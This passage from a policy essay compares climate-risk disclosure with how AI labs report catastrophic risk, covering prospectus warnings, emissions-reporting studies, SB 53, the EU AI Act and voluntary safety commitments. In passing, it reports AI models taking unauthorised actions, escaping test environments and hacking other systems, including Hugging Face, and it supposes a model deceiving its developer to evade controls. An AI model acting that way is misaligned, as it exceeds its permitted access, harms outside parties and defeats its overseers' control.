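Legal protection explains much of the prospectus. US investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, while an extra page of warnings costs almost nothing. More than six weeks before Anthropic filed publicly, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word the end of civilisation as a risk factor. The warning mainly protects the company against lawsuits from shareholders who lose money. It does little for others harmed by the company's products, such as a hospital whose records someone stole with a model's help.

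The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic had for years risked little by talking about extinction, because such talk set it apart from less cautious rivals, and that the prospectus was different because officers and directors had to sign it. Signing does make most statements in a prospectus riskier, since a false one can be expensive, but an extinction warning is still fairly safe to sign. If it comes true, nobody will be left to sue, and if it doesn't, no investor has lost money by believing it. Investors also have little reason to pay less for a share because of a disaster that would destroy all their other investments too. Admitting to hacking or missing filters costs a company more.

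Legal caution before a public share sale cannot explain the earlier warnings. Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and the 2023 statement came long before either company prepared for such a sale.

One objection to the labs' warnings is that talk of extinction is marketing, because it advertises how powerful the product is. VandeHei and Allen report that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their models to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would benefit the companies already in the lead. The money at stake gives these critics reason to be suspicious. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and Coxon's post, which had more than 150 million views within days, came about a month before the company's expected share sale.

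Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that he left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his equity would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That doesn't rule out a financial motive for the colleagues who stayed, but an advertiser is unlikely to have chosen Hubinger's message that the company lacked a plan for its most dangerous product. VandeHei and Allen had spoken with dozens of people inside the labs over several months and found them increasingly frightened.

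Altman's record also counts against the marketing theory. In late 2023, while OpenAI was growing fast, he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that the world was heading for its best era yet. If fear sold AI products, he had little reason to play it down then. By September 2026, he sounded more pessimistic again.

The best evidence that a lab is candid is that it discloses embarrassing facts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of the company's periodic reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it "did not have to disclose". His new view assumes that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. METR's review suggests that Anthropic does reveal unwelcome facts, but softens them when a threshold is near.

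A company that fears its product and one that fears its competitors may both ask for regulation, so it is hard to tell sincere belief from a bid for favourable rules. The details of the proposed rules are more informative. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that was stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic's draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was unsure it was better than no bill. This is evidence for critics who doubt the labs' sincerity. But replacing many state rules with one national rule would also help small companies, so the override alone does not show that Anthropic wanted to keep competitors out.

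### Who denies the danger

Some of the most prominent people to dismiss AI risk work outside the labs. On 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Gearino (2026) noted in *AI’s Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* that Trump uses the same word for global warming. A senior Pentagon official had already dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop".

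Trump's position then shifted. In October, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Within about ten weeks, he had moved from rejecting the danger to acknowledging some of it while opposing strong rules. This new position is close to the definition of delay, and ExxonMobil took more than a decade to make a similar change.

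Executives at large technology companies have also played down the danger, mostly some years ago. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that labs use to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. These executives had money at stake, but their remarks, like Trump's, count as denial only if the speaker had good evidence of the danger, and no internal documents have shown that any of them did.

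Fossil fuel producers organised and paid for much of the denial of climate change. Several leading AI labs, by contrast, warn about the dangers of their own products, while politicians, a supplier and some other technology companies have dismissed those warnings. Campaigners who expect an AI version of the Global Climate Coalition, with the strongest labs paying scientists to dispute the danger, are probably wrong about where denial will come from.

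AI labs could become less open about the dangers of their products. Exxon began emphasising uncertainty only after warming had become front-page news. AI labs have so far issued most of their warnings while few binding rules applied to them. Their openness will be harder to maintain if a legislature uses those warnings to justify a law that costs them billions of dollars.

### Whether a warning can be a form of delay

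A lab that admits a danger and keeps building has not necessarily chosen delay, which also involves arguing against action or postponing it. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would keep building even if it sincerely wanted a rule that stopped everyone. Marks gave roughly this explanation when he said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

However, this explanation is convenient for a lab because it shifts the blame to rivals, much as ExxonMobil did by pointing to consumer demand. Each rival can give the same excuse. A lab's excuse is believable only if it supports rules that would bind itself as well as its rivals.

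The labs' conduct in September 2026 fits either interpretation. Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. In its draft prospectus, the company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

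Competition is a weaker excuse for giving safety a small share of computing power than for not slowing down. A lab that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival and achieve little, but safety research can help even if only one lab does it, because other labs can use the results. Anthropic could double safety's share of its research computing from 6% to 12% without anyone else's agreement, and it would still have 88% for everything else.

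## Risk reporting by companies, for climate and for AI

Anthropic published the 6% figure voluntarily and could withhold the next one. Most companies could once decide whether to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Several governments have since made companies report them, so researchers can check whether they pollute less once reporting is required.

### From voluntary reports to common standards

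Many companies first reported their emissions through the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), a voluntary scheme that set no binding standard and required no outside checks. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2009 survey in which British fund managers called the lack of detailed rules and audits an important barrier to using such reports. It also cites a study which found that British retailers counted different things, so investors could not easily tell which were doing better.

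Unchecked reports also let a company choose what to show. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) cites research on environmental and social reporting in which companies disclosed strategically instead of changing what they did. When companies choose which risks to report, they tend to pick those that threaten their own finances and neglect externalities, the risks of harm to the public.

In 2017, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), set up by an international body of financial regulators, recommended a common format for companies to report climate risk. A company would explain who oversees climate risk, how the risk could affect its business, how it manages the risk, and which measurements and targets it uses. The task force was mainly concerned with the danger climate change poses to a company and its investors, so a chain of seaside hotels may have a lot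 to report even if it emits little greenhouse gas.

The reports that followed gave researchers and regulators shared terms. In 2023, the International Sustainability Standards Board incorporated the recommendations into a global standard, which becomes binding where a government adopts it.

Companies usually report the damage they do to the climate under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sorts emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own plants and vehicles, Scope 2 covers those from the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers those from its suppliers and the use of its products. According to CDP figures quoted in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, Scope 3 emissions are on average 11.4 times the other two combined. An oil company's Scope 3 emissions include those from the petrol its customers burn, so a rule limited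 to Scopes 1 and 2 would cover its refineries but miss most of the climate damage.

### Whether reporting reduced emissions

From October 2013, Britain required listed companies to state their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports. The law did not require them to cut these emissions, and Downar and colleagues tested whether they did anyway.

Fuel prices and the economy also changed over this period, so comparing emissions before and after 2013 would not isolate the effect of the British law. The researchers instead used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group. Suppose British companies' emissions fell from 100 to 87, while those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe, which the law did not cover, fell from 100 to 95. The estimated effect of the law is the gap between 87 and 95, a reduction of a little over 8%.

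The study compared 24 British companies with just over 100 listed companies in other EU countries, from 2009 to 2018. It used Scope 1 data from the EU's carbon market, where accredited outsiders verify each plant's figures, so the quality of the measurements did not change when the law took effect. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, which suggests they were not just producing less. The researchers found no significant change in production costs or profit margins.

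The result is surprising because the law revealed very little new information. Anybody could already look up a plant's emissions in the carbon market's register and work out who owned it. The law made each company add up the emissions from its plants and report the total to its shareholders. Downar and colleagues compare this to a pillory because managers expected customers, employees and investors to think worse of a company with high emissions.

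However, the gap between the two groups closed after about two years, so the 8% cut is an average over the years after the law, not a permanent reduction.

The method also assumes that, without the law, emissions from British and other European companies would have followed the same path. Nobody can fully test this, but the two groups' emissions did move together for about three years before the law, which gives the assumption some support. They matched less well further back. Any other event in 2013 that affected only listed British companies would look like an effect of the law. The same law introduced other environmental reporting, which may have contributed to the measured effect.

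The 8% estimate excludes plants that had shut down, on the grounds that companies probably closed them for other reasons. Counting temporary and permanent closures as responses to the law would raise the estimated cut to about a quarter. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) puts the effect of the same law at about 16%, but it relies on voluntary reports and commercial estimates of emissions. The 8% estimate is safer because it uses verified figures.

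In the United States, reporting produced much more new information. From 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large industrial facilities, usually those emitting at least 25,000 tonnes a year, to measure their emissions. The programme began with more than 6,200 facilities, which produced about half of the country's emissions. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared them with Canadian facilities, whose emissions had been published since 2004. After the EPA published its first data in January 2012, US facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones.

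By then, facilities had been measuring their emissions for two years and had sent a first report to the EPA. Tomar found no significant fall in emissions during that period. This suggests that publication has an effect that measurement alone does not, although Tomar had to estimate the facilities' emissions for 2008 and 2009, before measurement began.

The data seem to have worked mainly by letting managers compare their plants with those of competitors. Facilities that were dirtier than their peers cut their emissions more. The effect was also larger in states whose senators favoured climate action, so managers may have feared that Congress would act if they didn't. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public, which we would expect if public shaming had driven the cuts.

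Some companies appear to have shifted emissions from power plants that had to report them to plants that were exempt. Yang, Muller and Liang, in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, found this shift at companies that owned both kinds of plant. They found that plants covered by the American programme lowered their emission rates by 7%, but found no reduction across whole companies. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), which summarises an earlier version of the research, reports that emissions rose by at least 25% at some small exempt plants.

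Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues also found that companies in the programme reduced their emissions relative to their size more than other companies did, but did not make larger absolute cuts. There is therefore fairly good evidence that reporting changes what happens at a reporting plant, but weaker evidence that it reduces the total amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

### Where the climate rules stand in late 2026

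Climate reporting spread for about a decade, but governments have recently cut back some of the most ambitious rules. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted climate rules that would have applied to nearly every public company. Lawsuits stopped the rules from taking effect, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Its Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026).

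The SEC voted in March 2025 to stop defending its climate disclosure rules and proposed on 29 May 2026 to rescind them. It called them "a dramatic overreach of the Commission's statutory authority" (quoted in Dewey, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*). Companies still have some duties under older law. Guidance from 2010 remains in place, and general rules on risk factors and financial statements can require a company to discuss climate change (Venable, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*).

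The EPA has also proposed to cut back the programme that Tomar studied. More than 8,000 facilities and suppliers reported for 2023, according to EPA's *GHGRP Reported Data*. In *EPN Comments on GHGRP Repeal* (2025), the Environmental Protection Network objected that the change would leave the country without a comprehensive and reliable record of its emissions.

The EU went further than the United States, then scaled back its rules. Its 2022 directive on sustainability reporting requires companies to report the harm they do as well as the risks they face. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which excludes most of the companies it would originally have covered.

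California passed two climate reporting laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report their emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report the financial risks they face from climate change. The first law covers about 1,971 companies and the second about 2,675, according to a court estimate quoted in The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Business groups sued, and Stempel (2026) reports in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* that opponents expected massive costs.

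On 9 November 2026, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let California enforce the Scope 1 and 2 requirements. The first reports were due the next day. The majority treated these figures as facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, and compared them to product warnings. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority also accepted studies showing that such reporting cuts emissions by about 7% to 8%.

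The panel found that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the constitutional right to free speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) gives the reasons. Scope 3 figures describe what other people do, rest partly on industry averages, and are only remotely connected to investors' decisions. SB 261 requires companies to predict uncertain events, such as future laws and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The judges saw this as forcing companies to express opinions on a contested political subject.

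The ruling is preliminary, and a lower court still has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without Scope 3. If the ruling stands, California can make an oil company report the emissions from its refineries but not those from the petrol it sells. The state had offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, but it may be able to later. *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, a 2026 conference paper by Tan, Luo and Su that compares countries, finds that reporting laws reduce Scope 3 emissions too.

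AI labs have been less open about their own emissions than ExxonMobil, which has published sustainability reports for years. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026) reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its emissions. Both are based in California and have revenue well above $1 billion, so SB 253 should apply to them. But a lab that rents its computing power from a cloud company can generally count the electricity as Scope 3, so the surviving requirements could miss much of the emissions from training a model.

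### What the largest companies say about AI risk

Reporting on AI risk today looks much like climate reporting before the task force, according to Saeri and colleagues. Their study is the first systematic review of what the world's largest companies say publicly about AI risk. They took the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They searched company websites and collected every company's annual report, which gave them 539 documents. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and a human reviewer made the final decision on whether each company had acknowledged each risk.

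To acknowledge a risk, a company only had to recognise that it existed or was relevant, without describing any response. Even so, 32 of the largest 100 companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. For this estimate, they counted each of the 100 randomly chosen companies nine times, because each stood for nine.

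| Risk | Largest 100 companies that acknowledged it | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 6.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
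| Misalignment (AI acting against human goals) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0.0% |

The five risks that companies acknowledged most often accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements. The same team had surveyed 272 specialists, and companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that these experts considered severe. Companies were more likely to acknowledge risks to which their own industry was vulnerable, but they still omitted a risk 77% of the time when the experts rated their industry extremely vulnerable to it.

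The pattern fits the idea that companies report what could hurt them. A bank can expect to be sued if its software discriminates against borrowers, and it loses money if a faked voice on the phone deceives its staff. But no bank will have to pay for contributing to an AI race. Discrimination also harms people outside the company, but the law already makes companies pay for some of that harm, which gives them a reason to discuss it.

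Some of the gaps in reporting are less worrying than they look. A cement maker that uses a chatbot to answer customers has little reason to warn the public about the concentration of power. Companies may also manage risks that they don't write about. The researchers emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, but only 16 replied.

Companies that build general-purpose AI have less excuse for not mentioning misalignment. Of the 13 among the largest 100, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, 11 (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged the risk of misalignment. With so few companies, one more document that mentions misalignment could raise the second figure to 23%. The researchers also excluded model cards, the technical reports published with individual models, where developers often discuss misalignment. The 15% therefore probably understates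 what developers have told specialists, and is a better measure of what they tell investors and the general public. Exxon's scientists similarly published their climate research in journals that few of the company's customers read.

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk, but only 68 acknowledged any risk. The companies rarely explained which risk each measure addressed, so outsiders could not judge whether the measures were likely to work.

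The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international reporting scheme, has had similar trouble. Nobody verifies the reports. Twenty-four organisations took part in the first round, which began in February 2025, and reviewers found their answers too general to compare. A second version, from May 2026, replaced open questions with more specific ones, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can still complete it without naming the AI risks it faces.

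### Scores for the labs

The study covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It can't show whether the strongest labs are more open about their risks than Alphabet or Meta. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that Anthropic, at least, is more open.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers launched in 2023, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they publish about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because the researchers changed some of the questions. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

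The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter asking labs to pause. Its reviewers grade labs on their safety practices as well as their openness. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its grades depend on the judgement of the experts it picks.

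The two indexes can rank the same company very differently because they measure different things. IBM scored 95 for publishing information, and a company could earn a high score by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model. Emissions reports avoid this ambiguity because the number they disclose also measures the harm.

### What the law requires of AI labs

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the closest thing in the United States to a law on reporting catastrophic AI risks. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

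Under the law, a lab must report a critical safety incident to a state agency within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As Saeri and colleagues note, the public does not see these reports. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. A break-in like that would probably have to qualify another way, for instance because a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

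SB 53 also forbids labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Exxon faced no legal duty this specific when it ran its advertorials. A prosecutor would still need to find out what the lab knew. The maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident. Under changes Hochul negotiated with legislators, the act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

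In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These developers give technical documents to regulators, but Saeri and colleagues point out that the Act does not require companies to publish an account of the AI risks they face or create. The EU has postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027 or later.

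The Commission has stronger powers than California. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover these tests. If they are right, a lab could harm outsiders during a test without breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

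The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling could make American AI laws harder to defend in court. A summary of catastrophic risk is a prediction about uncertain events, like the climate assessments the judges objected to in SB 261. California could answer that the summary is more like a product warning, because SB 53 requires a lab to report on its own product and tests. A requirement to report incidents or the results of a particular test would be easier to defend, because these are facts about things that have already happened.

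### Reporting without a common unit

Companies can report their greenhouse gas emissions as a single total, an advantage that AI reporting lacks. They convert methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, then add everything up. Downar and colleagues call greenhouse gases a relative exception, since other subjects of corporate responsibility, such as labour practices, have no agreed measure. AI risks have no common unit either, so a lab cannot add a 1% chance of a biological attack to the harm from a biased hiring tool and report the total.

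Reporting seems to work by letting managers compare their company with its competitors. In Tomar's study, a manager could see that a competitor made the same product with fewer emissions and look for the reason. A manager at an AI lab can't make such a comparison from a competitor's statement that it "takes misalignment seriously."

Saeri and colleagues propose a standard list of risks as a partial substitute. Every large company would report on a few common risks, and some would report on others because of their industry or role in AI. Each company would also have to say which risks each of its safety measures addresses. This would make omissions obvious, but two labs could both write that they had addressed misalignment even if one had done far more.

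Reporting can work without a common unit if companies report things that anyone can count. Downar and colleagues cite research on an American law that made mining companies list accidents and safety citations in their annual reports. Although the information was already public, as with British emissions, safety improved at the mines of companies that had to report. An accident count leaves out many dangers in a mine, but investors can compare it from one year to the next.

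AI labs could report similar facts. Anthropic, for example, has admitted that a set of filters had been off for 11 months. Labs could also report how many days passed between discovering a break-in and telling the victim. A regulator could require them to report the share of research computing that goes to safety work, measured the same way at every lab and over a full year instead of one week.

Incident counts, however, can make the most careful lab look the most dangerous. A factory can work out its carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it buys, but a lab learns of many incidents only if it monitors its models closely, so the lab that monitors most closely may report the most incidents. To avoid penalising that lab, a regulator would also have to require a minimum level of monitoring, or send outsiders to check for incidents that labs had missed. Counts are also a poor guide to the risk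 of a catastrophe that has never happened, although near misses may give some warning.

Labs could also, like the power companies, move risk to where nobody has to report it. A lab can keep its most dangerous model for internal use if a rule covers only released models, or train just below the threshold if a rule applies only above a certain amount of computing power. SB 53 partly addresses internal use by requiring labs to summarize it, but only the state receives the summaries.

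Tomar's results give reason to doubt that such confidential reports will change much by themselves, since American factories made no significant emissions cuts while only the EPA could see their numbers. The parallel isn't exact, because the EPA was mainly collecting data for possible future rules, whereas a regulator with enough power could act at once on a report of a dangerous AI incident. Saeri and colleagues argue that companies need both confidential and public reporting. After a break-in, a lab could give the technical details to the regulator and publish the date, the type of harm and how long it took to respond. The public could then compare labs without learning how to repeat the attack.

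## Voluntary promises and lobbying in both industries

Governments asked companies to promise emissions cuts long before requiring them to report their emissions. The United States ran a series of voluntary climate programmes from the early 1990s and asked AI companies for safety promises in 2023, so researchers have had much longer to check the climate promises.

### American voluntary climate programmes

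In 1994, the US Department of Energy and the power industry's trade associations agreed on a programme called the Climate Challenge. The Clinton administration was considering a cap on emissions, and the industry wanted to show that it didn't need one. Each company chose its own target for 2000 and reported its progress every year. The department could not penalise a company that missed its target, and members could leave whenever they liked.

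Delmas and Montes-Sancho, in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared 82 power companies that joined a voluntary agreement with 51 that did not. They adjusted for each company's likelihood of joining, because companies already planning cuts might have been keener to join. Overall, members did not reduce their emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-members.

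The average combines two groups of members that behaved differently. The 61 companies that joined at the launch in March 1995 did make larger cuts than non-members, by an estimated 7.5% a year. That would add up to more than a third over five years, so large that the direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. The 21 companies that joined later got the same good publicity without making significantly larger cuts than non-members. Early joiners tended to come from states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, so they had more reason to expect regulation if the programme failed.

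Climate Wise, which ran from 1993 to 2000, was for industrial companies outside the power sector. Members estimated their emissions and set a goal for 2000, and the government gave them technical help (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007, *Evaluating Voluntary Programs in the United States*). A second programme, 1605(b), let companies report their reductions and choose the baseline for measuring them.

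*The performance of industrial sector voluntary climate programs* (Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih, 2011) matched plants in both programmes with similar plants outside them, using energy spending as a rough guide to emissions. It concluded that the programmes cut energy spending by no more than 10%, and probably by less than 5%. Plants in 1605(b) spent 4–8% less on electricity for at least three years. Plants in Climate Wise may have spent slightly more for two years, after which the difference disappeared.

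Climate Leaders followed in 2002, when the government was promoting voluntary programmes as an alternative to compulsory cuts. The EPA generally expected companies to set a goal within two years of joining. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found in *EPA and DOE Should Do More to Encourage Progress Under Two Voluntary Programs* (2006) that only 38 of the 74 members had set one by November 2005. Of the 36 that had not, 13 had joined in 2002.

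Some of the goals also allowed emissions to rise. Pfizer, for example, promised to cut its emissions per dollar of revenue by 35% between 2000 and 2007. A company that met this goal while doubling its revenue would emit 30% more.

Until February 2010, the EPA had no written policy for removing members of Climate Leaders that fell behind. According to the audit office's follow-up, the DOE refused to write one for a sister programme because it feared the threat of removal would put companies off joining. BusinessGreen's *EPA to kill Climate Leaders programme* reports that the EPA later decided to close Climate Leaders as compulsory reporting arrived.

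*Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* reports that share prices fell when companies announced they had joined Climate Leaders. Investors may have expected the companies to spend substantial sums on their promises, which suggests that an executive who wanted to keep such a promise could meet resistance from shareholders.

### What oil companies pledged and what they spent

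Oil companies later made much larger promises. Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared what the four companies said, planned and spent from 2009 to 2020. BP and Shell wrote increasingly about climate change and moving to clean energy, but in most years all four made many more pledges than concrete changes.

Between 2010 and late 2018, BP put a little over 2% of its capital spending into clean energy and Shell put in 1.33%. Chevron and ExxonMobil each spent less than 0.25%. Shell had pledged to invest $1–2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but it published a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion. In its 2019 annual report, BP pledged to shift investment away from fossil fuels. That year it also acquired rights to explore another 58,000 square kilometres for oil and gas.

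A company can reasonably need more than a few years to change its business, so the period since 2020 is a better test. In 2021, Shell promised to cut the carbon intensity of its products (emissions per unit of energy sold) by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Three years later, it dropped the 2035 target and weakened the 2030 one (Gabbatiss, 2024, *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*). BP had planned to spend $3–4 billion a year on low-carbon business by 2025. By October 2026, it was preparing to write off up to $4.5 billion after its retreat from green energy (Norman, 2026, *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*).

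The retreat went well beyond those two companies. Seven of the largest oil companies spent about $8.3 billion on low-carbon projects in 2025, down from around $24 billion in 2024, according to a brokerage report cited in IANS's *Oil majors reduce low‑carbon spending to invest in hydrocarbons* (2026). BloombergNEF found a fall of the same size, according to Holder's *Oil and gas majors slashed low carbon spending by 65 per cent*. Rystad Energy's *The $30 billion retreat* (2026) reports that all seven companies in its comparison have cut their plans, by a combined $30 billion or more up to 2028.

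These companies abandoned their pledges without having to deny climate change. They expected better returns from oil and gas, and no law required them to keep the pledges.

### Technology companies' emissions targets

Several companies that build or host AI models have also made climate promises, so their record is more direct evidence of how they treat promises that are expensive to keep. Google set a target of halving its emissions between 2019 and 2030. Microsoft promised that by 2030 it would remove more carbon from the air than it emits.

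Newell's *Stop Big Tech's Climate Destruction*, a report for a coalition of campaign groups, claims that emissions at Google, Microsoft and Amazon have grown to between two and four times their target levels. The comparison covers 2022 to 2025. Google's own figures support at least part of this. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites Google's report that its 2024 emissions were 51% higher than in 2019. If Google had cut emissions steadily towards its target, they would have been about 23% lower than in 2019, so its actual emissions were about twice the level on that path, which matches the bottom of the campaign's range.

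Microsoft had reported a 29% rise since 2020, largely because of new computing infrastructure for AI. The company figures that Schön and colleagues cite stop at 2024, so they can't confirm the campaign's total for 2025. Neither company has technically missed its main target, which is set for 2030. But both made their promises before the AI boom, and neither slowed its construction of data centres enough to stay on course.

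### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) from theft, and report publicly on what their models can do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

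*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

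A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for work that companies had not made public, although only one of the eight commitments required public reports. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the zeros on security went to companies that mostly do not develop models, and Apple had only had five months to act.

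Earlier signatories tended to score higher, as with the power companies that joined the Climate Challenge early. But the first AI companies to sign were mostly large, with more staff to write reports, so their scores may reflect size rather than sincerity. Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. The studies of climate programmes estimated this by comparing members with similar companies that had not joined, but most of the leading American AI labs signed, so there are few similar companies to compare them with.

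The commitments from an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, later joined by four others, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each company also promised to state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The researchers found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, which was among the main things they had promised in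 Seoul.

These scores measure what companies wrote, but not whether they followed it. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is a clearer example of poor conduct. The model was Google's strongest at the time, but the company published a safety report on it only about three weeks after the release. Google called the first release experimental, although the public could already use the model.

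### How labs revised their safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first major safety framework in September 2023. It promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. Mengesha finds that the early policies contained firm promises to halt work or withhold models that lacked the required safeguards.

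Labs then began to make their promises depend on what other labs did. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would benefit society less if other companies did not adopt similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

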